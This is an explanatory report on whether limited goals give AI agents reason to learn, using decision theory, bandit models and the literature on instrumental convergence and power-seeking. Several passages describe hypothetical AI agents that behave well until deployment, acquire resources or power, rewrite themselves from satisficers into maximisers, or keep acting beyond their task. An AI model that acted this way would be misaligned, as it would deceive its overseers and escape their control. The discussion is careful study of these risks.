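# Do narrow, bounded and short-horizon goals give AI agents reason to improve their world models?

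## What it means for a goal to reward accurate beliefs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. The shared instrumental goals usually include survival, resources and better knowledge. Knowledge is included because an agent will tend to choose better if its beliefs are true, whatever its final goal, though how much better may depend on the goal.

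An agent that has to sort today's post benefits from knowing that a smudged 7 is a 7 and that the Leeds bag hangs third from the left. It gains nothing from a faster sorting method that takes a week to learn, because by then the post will have gone. For an equally capable agent that has to make a postal service as good as possible, for ever, a week is a trivial amount of time. So, perhaps, is a decade spent studying where people will live, what fuel will cost, how machines wear out and how to study such things better. Does the sorter have a weaker version of the same reason to learn, or does it have almost no reason to learn more once it can read the addresses?

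### The thesis and Bostrom's limits on it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In the talk, he said that a system that can improve its algorithms, or the rate at which it learns within its domain, will have "better performance forever", and he expected systems to be strongly motivated to make such changes. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that a system uses resources once to become more efficient and benefits for the rest of its life, so earlier improvements are worth more. His example is a chess robot that would seek computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, so there is always another game in which it could benefit from playing better. If its goal were to win a single game this afternoon, it would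 benefit from an improvement only in that game.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of the five he discusses is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions and make it more likely to succeed. For similar reasons, he argued, agents will tend to value many kinds of information.

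Many kinds of knowledge and rationality are useful to an agent, but far from all, and Bostrom spends most of his discussion on the exceptions. Information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has no value for it. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire and uses storage and processing, so an agent may prefer to know less and even to be less intelligent. An agent that can consult reliable experts may be indifferent to having expertise of its own. A bettor whose probabilities are inconsistent can be offered a set of bets that guarantees a loss (philosophers call this a Dutch book), but an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by leaving its probabilities inconsistent. Some agents may also have ignorance of certain facts among their final goals, or may do better in their dealings with others by not knowing something.

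Bostrom's strong claim has two conditions: the agent must have "fairly unbounded" goals, and it must be able to reach superintelligence before anyone else does, which might give it a decisive advantage. Cognitive enhancement may then enormously increase its ability to achieve its goals. "At least in this special case", Bostrom writes, a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. An agent with an open-ended goal and a hundred equally able rivals falls outside the case, as does the post sorter, however clever it is. Bostrom does not rule out that limited goals also give reason to learn, and his footnote on an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips suggests that they can. He does not say how fast the reason weakens as conditions move further from the special case.

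Later writers have argued mostly about power, and some have reached similar conclusions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but doubts how much it predicts, and thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that the leading defences do not establish the thesis in the strong form that arguments about AI catastrophe need. A draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, does consider cognitive enhancement and is more critical. It argues that if an agent's desires are random, we should not think her more likely than not to make choices that promote cognitive enhancement. Assuming random desires is a fair way to test a claim about almost any goal, but it does not show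 which goals give an agent reason to learn.

### What a piece of knowledge is worth

An agent moves through states of the world by taking actions. For example, a van is loaded at the depot (a state), the agent sends it by the coast road (an action), and the van either arrives before noon or doesn't (the next state). A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A world model is information, explicit or implicit, that lets an agent predict what follows from its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely as any estimate of the transition probabilities whose errors stay within a known limit. This information may be implicit in the policy, without the agent holding anything like a map, and Richens and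 colleagues prove theorems about when the policy must contain it.

Decision theory has a measure of how much an agent with a given goal should care about improving such a model. The value of information, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace to work by Howard in 1966, is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts:

value of information = (expected value of the best choice after learning) − (expected value of the best choice before learning)

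The first term is an average over the things the agent might learn, since it does not yet know which of them it will be. With *a* for an action, *x* for what the agent might learn and *U* for how well the outcome serves the goal, the formula reads:

VOI = E over x [ max over a of E(U | a, x) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper on decisions in which thinking uses resources, gives the example of an investor choosing between a stock and a bond. The bond always pays 1. The stock pays 3 in a good state, which has probability 2/3, and loses 4 in a bad one. An investor who doesn't know the state expects (2/3 × 3) − (1/3 × 4) = 2/3 from the stock, and so buys the bond for a payoff of 1. An investor who could learn the state first would buy the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an expected payoff of (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 1) = 7/3. Learning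 the state is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

If the bond instead pays 4, it beats the stock in both states, so the investor buys it either way and the value of information is 4 − 4 = 0. Learning the state would improve the investor's world model as much as before, but it would no longer change the decision. Further information is also worth less as knowledge accumulates. If the bond pays 1 again and the investor is already 99% sure of the good state, buying the stock has an expected payoff of 2.93. Certainty would raise the expected payoff to 2.98, a gain of only 0.05.

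A rational agent never expects free information to worsen its results, because it can always act as it would have without the information. I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's requirements, which are that the agent's choice must not alter the probabilities of the states it is unsure about, its plans must stay consistent over time, and its prior probabilities must be well behaved. The first requirement can fail when the agent competes with other agents, and more information can then hurt it. Even when the theorem holds, it shows only that the expected value of free information is never negative, whatever the agent's goal. An agent has reason to spend resources on information only if the expected benefit is greater than the value of those resources.

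Whether learning the state is worth its cost also depends on the agent's horizon, which is the number of future steps whose results count for the agent. Suppose that learning the state costs 5, that the state never changes, and that the investor makes the same choice once at every step without seeing any results along the way. With a horizon of one step, the gain of 4/3 does not cover the cost. Three steps bring only 4, but four bring 5.33, so the investor should pay if the horizon is at least four steps. Agents may also discount the future. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a gain is multiplied for each further step into the future. With an endless horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the gains add up to (4/3) ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 13.3, and the investor should pay. With a factor of 0.5, they add up to about 2.7, so the investor should never pay, even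 though the task never ends. Bostrom similarly notes that even a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped if it discounted the future steeply enough.

Giving an agent more options does not always make information more valuable to it. If the investor can also choose a third option, a deposit that pays 4 for certain, the value of knowing the state falls from 4/3 to zero. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added together. Adding a second, independent investment therefore cannot lower the value of information to the investor.

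Running the postal service forever resembles the second change. It includes today's sorting and adds tomorrow's, along with the routes and the vans, so if the payoffs add up, any information is worth at least as much to the service as to the sorter. This ranking does not hold for open-ended and limited goals in general. For example, being able to read a smudged postcode helps the sorter but not an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi forever.

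### The ways a goal can be limited

In this report, a "limited" goal is one that is narrow, bounded or short-horizon, though people who argue about limited goals often mean only one of these. Success at a narrow goal depends on a small part of the world. An agent can fully achieve a bounded goal, after which more effort adds nothing. Success at a short-horizon goal depends only on what happens within a short time. An open-ended goal has no point of completion and no time limit.

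*Task (AI goal)*, an entry on Arbital, a site that explains problems in AI alignment, defines a "task" as a goal that has all the limits at once. An AI can satisfy it completely while acting only within some confined region, finishing by some date and spending a finite amount of effort. The example is an enchanted broomstick that must fill one cauldron before one o'clock and reaches the highest possible score once the cauldron is 90% full. A companion entry, *Task AGI*, contrasts an AI that carries out such tasks with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own and would presumably attempt all-out self-improvement. The entry adds that an AI with limited tasks would not automatically refrain from this. Most goals outside such definitions are limited in some respects and not in others.

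| Goal | Narrow | Bounded | Short-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort today's post | yes | yes | yes |
| Prove one theorem | yes | yes | no |
| Answer any question within ten seconds | no | yes | yes |
| Earn as much as possible by midnight | no | no | yes |
| Win as many chess games as possible | yes | no | no |
| Make a postal service as good as possible, for ever | no | no | no |

A goal can reward extensive knowledge even if it is bounded or has a short horizon. Proving one theorem is a bounded goal, since a finished proof leaves nothing to add, but it may take years, and an agent could sensibly spend the first year learning new mathematics. Answering any question within ten seconds is a short-horizon goal. There is hardly time to learn anything once the question arrives, so success depends on knowing a little about nearly everything beforehand.

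A sharper test is available for narrow goals. Everitt and colleagues draw a decision as a diagram of variables joined by causal arrows, and ask which variables an agent would do better for knowing before it decides. Their example is a system that predicts applicants' university grades. In the imaginary population, the quality of an applicant's schooling affects the grade and gender does not, so knowing the applicant's high school can improve the prediction but knowing their gender cannot. Knowing a variable has no value if, given the agent's other observations, nothing in the diagram connects that variable with the agent's success. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, no test that uses only the diagram can rule out more variables. A goal is narrow if this test rules out most variables in the world.

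How much an agent can ignore depends on its surroundings as well as on the wording of its goal. Chess looks like a narrow goal, but if someone might unplug Omohundro's chess robot, that person's plans are also worth knowing for the robot.

Time has complications of its own. A myopic agent is the extreme case of a short horizon: it counts only the immediate result of its next action. It may still run for ten years, and be myopic on every day of them. Nor do hours measure the difficulty of a task very well. Richens and colleagues use goal depth, the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve to complete a task. Their maintenance robot can repair a machine through a long series of steps, each with its own required result, or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair is deep. Finding the engineer counts as a single sub-goal, even if the search takes all afternoon. (They also write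 of "bounded" agents, by which they mean agents with a guaranteed level of competence up to some depth. That is a fact about ability and has no bearing on whether the goal has an end.)

### An agent's own reasons, and selection pressure

The value of information measures an agent's own reason to learn. A system can also have accurate beliefs because of selection pressure, the tendency of training or developers to favour systems with a trait, whether or not the system itself has a reason to acquire it.

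*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how this works in reinforcement learning, where a training process rewards the consequences of behaviour. Training strengthens a computation inside the system, such as one that triggers a grab whenever rubbish is near, if the actions it makes more likely earn reward. The system doesn't have to want the reward or want to become better at grabbing. Training could strengthen an ability to predict where the vans will be at noon in the same way. Developers also do some of the selecting when they test a model and decide whether to release it or train it further.

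An agent's own reasons for keeping or discarding knowledge are easily confused with the selection pressures that shaped it. Bostrom uses the sea squirt to illustrate an agent that prefers less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The example illustrates well what can happen to knowledge after a bounded task is over, but natural selection shaped this behaviour, and the larva presumably never compared the upkeep of a brain with its uses. *Selection Theorems*, an essay that calls for proofs about what kinds of agent evolution, machine learning and markets favour, mentions a wider regularity: organisms that stay in one place do not usually develop brains.

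The two sources can also differ in how much they improve an agent's beliefs. Omohundro observed that rivals in markets and in nature put pressure only on the irrationalities they currently exploit, whereas a system that examined its own design could fix every weakness it could foresee, if the repair did not take too many resources. Training on very varied material, meanwhile, can leave a system with knowledge that no single task would have given it reason to acquire. An agent that sorts today's post may already be able to read Georgian script and explain the tides, but this is not evidence that sorting today's post gave it a reason to learn. Better evidence would be whether the agent takes the time to learn now, for example by looking up an address or asking a question when it could guess and move on.

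### Four positions

One view is that limited goals give an agent little reason to learn, because learning takes effort up front and its benefits end with the task. The opposing view is that even a finite goal rewards ever better knowledge, since an agent can always become a little more certain that it has succeeded. A third view is that the variety of an agent's goals matters more than their length, so a system with many short, varied tasks needs a better world model than a system with a single long one. Others think that training supplies the knowledge whatever the goal, so a system will already have an accurate world model before anyone gives it a task.

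## The view that limited goals reward little learning

On this view, an agent with a limited goal should learn what it needs for its task and then stop, because the benefits of learning end with the task. Bostrom could accept this, since he made his strongest claim only for agents with fairly unbounded goals. The view adds an account of how quickly the reason to learn weakens as the goal becomes more limited.

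### Learning as an investment

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options and keep to its choice for the rest of its task. The known option gives a reward of 0.6 per round. The untried option gives a reward of *p* per round, where *p* is fixed and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before choosing, the agent can run a test that reveals *p* but subtracts 0.5 from its total reward.

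Without the test, the agent should take the known option, because the untried one pays only 0.5 on average. With the test, it can take the untried option whenever *p* is above 0.6. The chance of this is 0.4 and the improvement then averages 0.2, so the test gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per round. In general form:

gain per round = (1 − 0.6)² ÷ 2 = 0.08

The test is worth taking only if more than 0.5 ÷ 0.08 = 6.25 rounds remain, so an agent with seven rounds left should take it and an agent with six should not. With a thousand rounds left, an agent would expect to gain 80 from the test, before subtracting the 0.5 it gives up to take it. All three agents could be equally intelligent and know equally little about *p*.

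Discounting has a similar effect, as it did for the investor. In an endless task, the test is worth buying only if the discount factor γ is above 0.84.

One can also ask how good the agent's present option must be before the test stops being worth its price. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain how to answer such questions with the "Pandora's box" problem from economics. An agent faces a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside and a cost to open. It can open as many as it likes but keeps only one reward. If *v* is the reward in a box, α the best reward found so far and *c* the cost of opening the box, then opening it and stopping is better than stopping at once if

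E[ max(v − α, 0) ] > c

The value of α that makes the two sides equal is the box's Gittins index. Once the agent has a reward higher than the index of every closed box, it should stop opening boxes.

The same calculation applies to the test. With *N* rounds left, the agent should skip the test if a known option yields more than 1 − 1/√N per round. That threshold is 0.5 with four rounds left, 0.8 with 25, 0.9 with 100 and 0.99 with 10,000. With fewer than four rounds left, the test is not worthwhile whatever the known option yields. A longer task justifies testing in more cases, but an agent that already gets 0.995 per round should decline the test even with 10,000 rounds left.

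A bounded goal can remove the gain from learning. Suppose the agent has ten rounds and wants to collect 3 units. The known option gets it there in five rounds, and anything it could earn in the other five has no value to it. If the target is 6 units instead, the known option reaches it in exactly ten rounds. An agent that wanted as many units as possible should take the test, for an expected net gain of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but an agent that wants 6 units should refuse it. After giving up 0.5 units for the test, it could reach its target only if *p* were at least 0.65, so the test would replace certain success with a 35% chance.

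If the target is above 6 units, the known option cannot reach it, so the agent has to choose the untried one. Knowing *p* in advance would not change that choice either. The test therefore doesn't help the agent at any target, but this result depends on the known option being perfectly reliable. If it sometimes failed, the agent could benefit from finding out which option was safer.

### Learning by trying

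Often an agent can learn about an option only by taking it. Statisticians study this situation as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing how rewarding each one is, and sees only the reward from the option it has just chosen.

Suppose the agent in the example can now switch between options every round, and no test is available. One round with the untried option reveals *p*. The agent expects 0.5 from that round instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.1, but it expects to gain 0.08 in every round that follows. With two rounds left, only one follows the trial, so the expected gain is smaller than the loss. With three left, the expected gain is 0.16, so the agent should try the new option.

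With one round left, the agent has no reason to explore, because the information would arrive after its last choice. A myopic agent is always in this position. It may still seek information that arrives before it acts. For example, a test of *p* that took less than 0.08 from the payoff would be worth running for a single round. But a myopic agent will never accept a lower expected payoff now in order to choose better later.

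The mathematics of bandits shows where the reason to explore comes from. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, compares an uncertain option with a safe one that always pays λ. The advantage of having the uncertain option available is

V = max( m − λ + γ E[V′], 0 )

*m* is the payoff the agent expects from the uncertain option this round, and V′ is the advantage that remains once it has seen the result and revised its beliefs. The zero stands for switching permanently to the safe option. The term multiplied by γ contains everything the agent could gain from learning. If γ is 0, only m − λ is left, so the agent takes whichever option has the higher expected payoff, and its uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

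In a bandit problem, the Gittins index of an option is the guaranteed payoff that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payoff and trying the option. The index therefore includes the value of what the agent would learn by trying the option. If the task never ends and the discount factor is constant, the best policy is to always take the option with the highest index.

The untried option has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the discount factor, but its index rises as the agent becomes more patient. The table gives the index for two versions of the option. In one, a single trial reveals *p*, and the index is 1 ÷ (1 + √(1 − γ)). In the other, each trial yields 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns more slowly. The horizon in the second column is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), a common way to convert a discount factor into a number of rounds.

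| Discount factor | Equivalent horizon (rounds) | Index if one trial reveals *p* | Index if each trial pays 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.586 | 0.559 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.817 | 0.761 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.870 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should ignore the untried option if it already has one that yields a reward of 0.6. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should give up a guaranteed reward of 0.85 to try it.

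Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, studies extremely patient agents whose belief about an option's average reward follows a normal distribution. He proves that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the option's index approaches the γ-quantile of that belief. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 therefore treats the option roughly as if it gave a reward that the agent thinks the option's true average has only a one in a thousand chance of exceeding. The proof uses an agent that explores the option for a fixed period and then either gives it up or commits to it for ever. If the agent is patient enough, the reward lost by exploring is tiny compared with the value of perhaps finding something excellent.

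Uncertainty itself can make an option attractive to such an agent. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that the Gittins index never falls when the agent is less sure of the average payoff. Russo also warns that upper confidence bound algorithms, a popular family of exploration rules, can explore wastefully when payoffs are noisy and the task is short. They give uncertain options a bonus without properly accounting for the horizon.

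*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that the index policy is not always the best one when a task has a fixed deadline, although with two options and few rounds it behaves almost identically to the best policy. For the example, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last round. If each trial of the new option gives a reward of 1 or 0 and the known option gives 0.6, the agent should try the new option with four rounds left but not with three. An agent that begins with a thousand rounds will eventually have three left, and from then on it has no more reason to start exploring than an agent whose whole task is three rounds long.

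### Stopping while still wrong

Even a fully rational agent can stop learning before it has found the best option. Suppose the discount factor is 0.75, a known option yields 0.6, and each trial of an untried option yields 1 or 0. The untried option's index is 0.621, so the agent tries it. Half the time, the first trial yields 0. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry that reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper, gives an index of 0.4256 after one failure. (The table's counts include the starting belief as one win and one loss.) The index is now below 0.6, so the agent goes back to the known option.

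The agent will never try the other option again. As Edwards points out, once the safe option is the best choice it remains so, because taking it teaches the agent nothing new. Yet there is a 16% chance that the abandoned option is better. If *p* is above 0.6, the agent has a one in five chance of abandoning that option after a single unlucky trial.

The agent could have worked out these odds beforehand and still been right to follow its policy, because it would expect to lose more from further trials than it gained. A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index after one failure is still about 0.70, so the agent tries again. With a factor of 0.5, the agent never tries the new option and misses every case in which it is better.

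Economists call this incomplete learning. In 1974, Michael Rothschild described it for a shop that does not know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. Even if the shop experiments in the way that maximises its expected discounted profit, there is some chance that it ends up charging the less profitable price for ever. In 1988, David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer showed that, in a much broader class of problems, the agent's beliefs settle in the long run, but not always on the truth. Whether the best policy leads to complete learning depends on the problem.

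These results support the claim that rational agents can have good reason to remain ignorant. They also make the contrast between limited and open-ended goals less sharp, since Rothschild's shop operates indefinitely. It discounts future profits, but so might many agents with endless tasks. When errors persist, the agent knows the payoff of the option it uses and is wrong only about the one it has abandoned, so its world model can be accurate wherever it acts and poor elsewhere.

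### The parallel argument about power

Writers on AI risk have mostly made this argument about power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether developers could make AI systems safer by giving them short-term objectives, which he calls myopic even when they extend beyond a single action. Agents with long-term objectives have more time to gain and use power, and can more easily justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until people deploy them. Agents with short-term objectives are "on a much tighter schedule", so they have weaker incentives to deceive people or acquire resources when the benefits would come only in the long run. He adds that they are more likely to give up a form of power once they are done with it.

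Carlsmith thinks myopia might well help, but has two reservations about relying on it. First, people and institutions have long-term aims, such as running companies and managing scientific experiments, and will probably want AI systems that pursue them. Systems with short-term objectives could do parts of the work while humans stay involved, but competition would push towards automating more of it. Second, developers may struggle to produce myopic systems. Many training methods select systems for good performance without directly controlling their objectives, and training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce longer-term objectives by default. He grants, though, that myopia may be easier to create and check for than most other properties of an objective.

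Both reservations concern whether anyone will build such agents and whether they will succeed, not whether a short horizon weakens the incentive. He makes a stronger challenge to the investment argument in passing, when he remarks that an extremely capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time, and that how short the horizon must be depends on what the system can do within it. The incentive to learn also depends on how much the agent can do in the time, because the benefit of the test in the example builds up over rounds, not hours. An agent that takes a week over each decision needs seven weeks to justify the test, whereas one that makes a thousand decisions a second needs seven milliseconds. Even "sort today's post" could therefore last long enough for a fast agent to benefit from learning.

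Reinforcement-learning theory offers a formal analogue. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. In its main example, the agent can go left or right, and going right leaves it with more options. If the reward in every state is an independent draw from the same distribution, then at a discount factor of 0 the two moves are equally likely to be best, because only the next state counts. At a factor of 1, only the long-run average counts, and the best policies tend to head for the parts of the environment that offer more places to end up. The paper also proves that going right tends to be optimal at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so a slight concern for the future is enough in this example. In other environments, which action brings more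 power can depend on the discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which one action brings more power at a factor near 0 but less at a factor near 1, since an impatient agent gains most from having many choices immediately. Tarsney counts information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing power, which suggests a link with learning. But the agents in these theorems act as if they already knew every transition probability, so the results do not show how much an agent without that knowledge should give up to get it.

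### Useful for a goal, but not pursued

Accurate beliefs can be useful to an agent that does not pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would increase an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

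Goal Realization is easy to accept when applied to accuracy, because a sorter that knew where every letter in the pile was meant to go would make fewer mistakes. But Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization. The sorter could identify some smudged addresses by opening the envelopes and reading the letters, but if it also cares about privacy, it will leave them sealed and accept a few errors.

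Thorstad explains the gap by arguing that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. The investment argument adds an explanation that applies even to an agent with a single goal and no scruples. Even if the sorter cared only about today's post, it would still turn down the method that takes a week to learn.

He also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it to an extreme degree. He is concerned with agents that might seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he points out that most people who want to be paid for their work do not want to rule the world. A similar distinction applies to knowledge. A sorter that looks up an unfamiliar street is pursuing accuracy, but this is not evidence that it would also study road planning or try to improve its own memory. The distinction does not by itself favour the view that limited goals are special,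 because an agent with an open-ended goal can also have scruples and can also stop at a moderate amount of something useful.

### When learning is nearly free

The result of the worked example depends heavily on how much the test reduces the agent's payoff. If the test subtracts 0.05 instead of 0.5, it is worth running even with one round left. An AI agent can look up a street in a fraction of a second, so the post sorter should do it. The agent compares the deduction with the gain per round multiplied by the number of rounds, so making the deduction a hundred times smaller has the same effect on its decision as giving it a hundred times as many rounds. An agent with a short task can therefore have as much reason to learn as one with a long task, if its information is easier to get. Some learning also takes no separate effort. A sorter that handles a thousand letters will see which streets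 come up often just by sorting them.

This reply refutes the claim that agents with limited goals have almost no reason to learn, but it does not show that they have reason to keep learning. Suppose an agent faces an unlimited row of Pandora's boxes, each holding a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and will keep just one of them. If opening a box deducts 0.005 from the agent's total reward, each box's index is 0.9, so the agent opens boxes until it finds a reward above 0.9, which takes ten boxes on average. If the deduction falls to 0.00005, the index rises to 0.99 and the agent opens a hundred boxes on average. Making the deduction a hundred times smaller therefore leads the agent to open ten times as many boxes before it stops. The agent has reason to stop short of the highest possible reward unless there is no deduction.

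Some useful knowledge is also unlikely to become quick enough to acquire for an agent with a short deadline. Looking up the result of an experiment may take a second, but if nobody has done the experiment, the agent has to wait for the seeds to grow or the metal to crack, however fast it thinks. Even a one-second lookup uses a tenth of the time available to an agent that has to answer within ten seconds.

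The view survives only as a claim about large investments in learning. An agent with a short task can have good reason to check an address, read a manual or run a quick test. It has little reason to develop a general theory, run a long experiment or redesign its own methods of reasoning if most of the benefits would come after the task ends. Omohundro had these larger kinds of learning in mind when he spoke of better performance forever.

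The argument also applies to fewer limited goals than its name suggests, because it gets weaker the more decisions an agent has left that new knowledge could improve. It applies fully to a myopic agent and to one that has already finished its task. It is much weaker for an agent starting a long search for a proof, or for Omohundro's chess robot, because each has many decisions left that a better method could improve.

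## The view that even a finite goal rewards ever better knowledge

The agent that wanted 3 units had nothing left to learn after collecting them only because it was certain that it had collected them. Outside such examples, an agent can nearly always doubt whether it has succeeded, and better knowledge can make success slightly more probable. On this view, an agent therefore has reason to keep improving its world model even when its goal is limited.

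### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom makes the argument in his footnote on an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and to correct any mistakes. It could then run further batches of tests. Each would bring much less benefit than the one before, but the agent would continue "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility".

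Suppose there is a 10% chance that the finished batch has a fault the agent has not noticed. If there is a fault, each check has a 90% chance of finding it, and the agent then repairs it. The chance of failure therefore falls to 1% after one check, 0.1% after two and 0.01% after three. The probability of success rises by 0.09, then 0.009, then 0.0009, or in general:

gain from check number *k* = 0.9 × 10^(−*k*)

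If checks have no drawback, every one is worth making, and the agent never stops. If each check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.001 of its probability of success, it stops after two, because the third would raise that probability by only 0.0009. If the drawback is a thousand times smaller, equivalent to losing a millionth, the agent makes only three more checks and stops after five.

Checking the clips helps the agent only because it can replace bad ones. Looking alone does not make success more likely, since the agent's confidence after looking must on average equal its confidence before. If the agent had run out of wire and could not replace a bad clip, even a check that took no time or resources would not help it.

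An agent that wanted three clips, or three million, would stop checking at the same point as one that wanted 32, if it faced the same chance of failure and each check took the same effort. The result depends on how much effort a check takes and on whether the agent prefers a higher probability of success however small the increase. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* makes a similar distinction, based on whether a bounded amount of effort is enough.

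A bounded goal can even make endless checking more likely. Suppose an agent wants as many good clips as possible, and one clip in ten comes out faulty. Checking an old clip would gain it at most 0.1 of a good clip on average, but in the same time it could make a new one and gain 0.9. It should leave the old clips alone and perhaps study how to make clips faster. The agent that wants 32 clips has no other use for its remaining wire, computers and time, so it loses nothing by checking again.

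But an agent learns little about the wider world by checking the same clips repeatedly. For the argument to extend that far, the agent needs a reason to look beyond the clips, and the most likely one is doubt about its own instruments. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its gauge is misreading and the clips are the wrong size, measuring them again with that gauge cannot bring the chance of failure below one in a thousand. The agent would have to learn how gauges fail. After that it might examine its camera, its memory and what the person who ordered the clips meant by "paperclip". In Arbital's example, the enchanted broomstick has doubts of this kind. The cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's camera may be malfunctioning or its memory may be wrong, so it pours in another bucket to be slightly surer, and eventually floods the workshop.

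A small goal can give an agent reason to seek broad knowledge, but the value of that knowledge is limited. An agent that is already 99.9% likely to succeed can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much it learns. It will pursue that gain only if the drawbacks of doing so are smaller.

Bostrom makes a similar case for goals limited in space. A superintelligence without rivals that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it. It could use them to defend the planet, or to build computers that worked out better ways of using the planet's own resources. His argument again depends on expansion requiring few resources at the outset. If a single self-copying probe can start the process, even a marginal benefit may justify launching it. He adds that discounting the future would not necessarily end the expansion, because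 the resources needed to launch a probe in a hundred million years would be discounted by the same factor as its benefit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could still spend extra energy making sure the car was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An agent that wants the car to be red at noon has reason to check the paint until then, but it has no reason to guard the car afterwards unless it also wants the car to stay red, which is a goal with no time limit.

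They also argue that an AI with many preferences is unlikely to be content, because a single preference that it can never fully satisfy gives it a use for more resources. That is correct, but additional preferences can also give it reasons not to take those resources. If the paperclip agent cares even slightly about leaving electricity for other people, this may outweigh a gain of 0.0009. It therefore matters how much an agent still wants, as well as whether it wants anything. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying unintended preferences when they would give up little by doing so, since refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

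### Settling for "good enough"

A maximiser always takes the best plan. An obvious remedy is to build a satisficer instead, which accepts any plan above a threshold, such as a 95% chance of success. With this rule, Arbital's broomstick can fill the cauldron and stop. The paperclip agent would check once, raising its chance of success from 90% to 99%, and would have no reason to check again.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that the remedy may not last. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If *U* is what they both value, then:

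E(*U*, if a maximiser of *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, if a satisficer of *U* exists)

Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its threshold. It could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out the plan. This may take less effort than carrying out the plan as a satisficer, if the agent can easily rewrite itself. The new maximiser would then make all the checks that the satisficer would have skipped.

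A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, who is content with an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (½ × 8) + (½ × 9) = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, which would raise her expected total to 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

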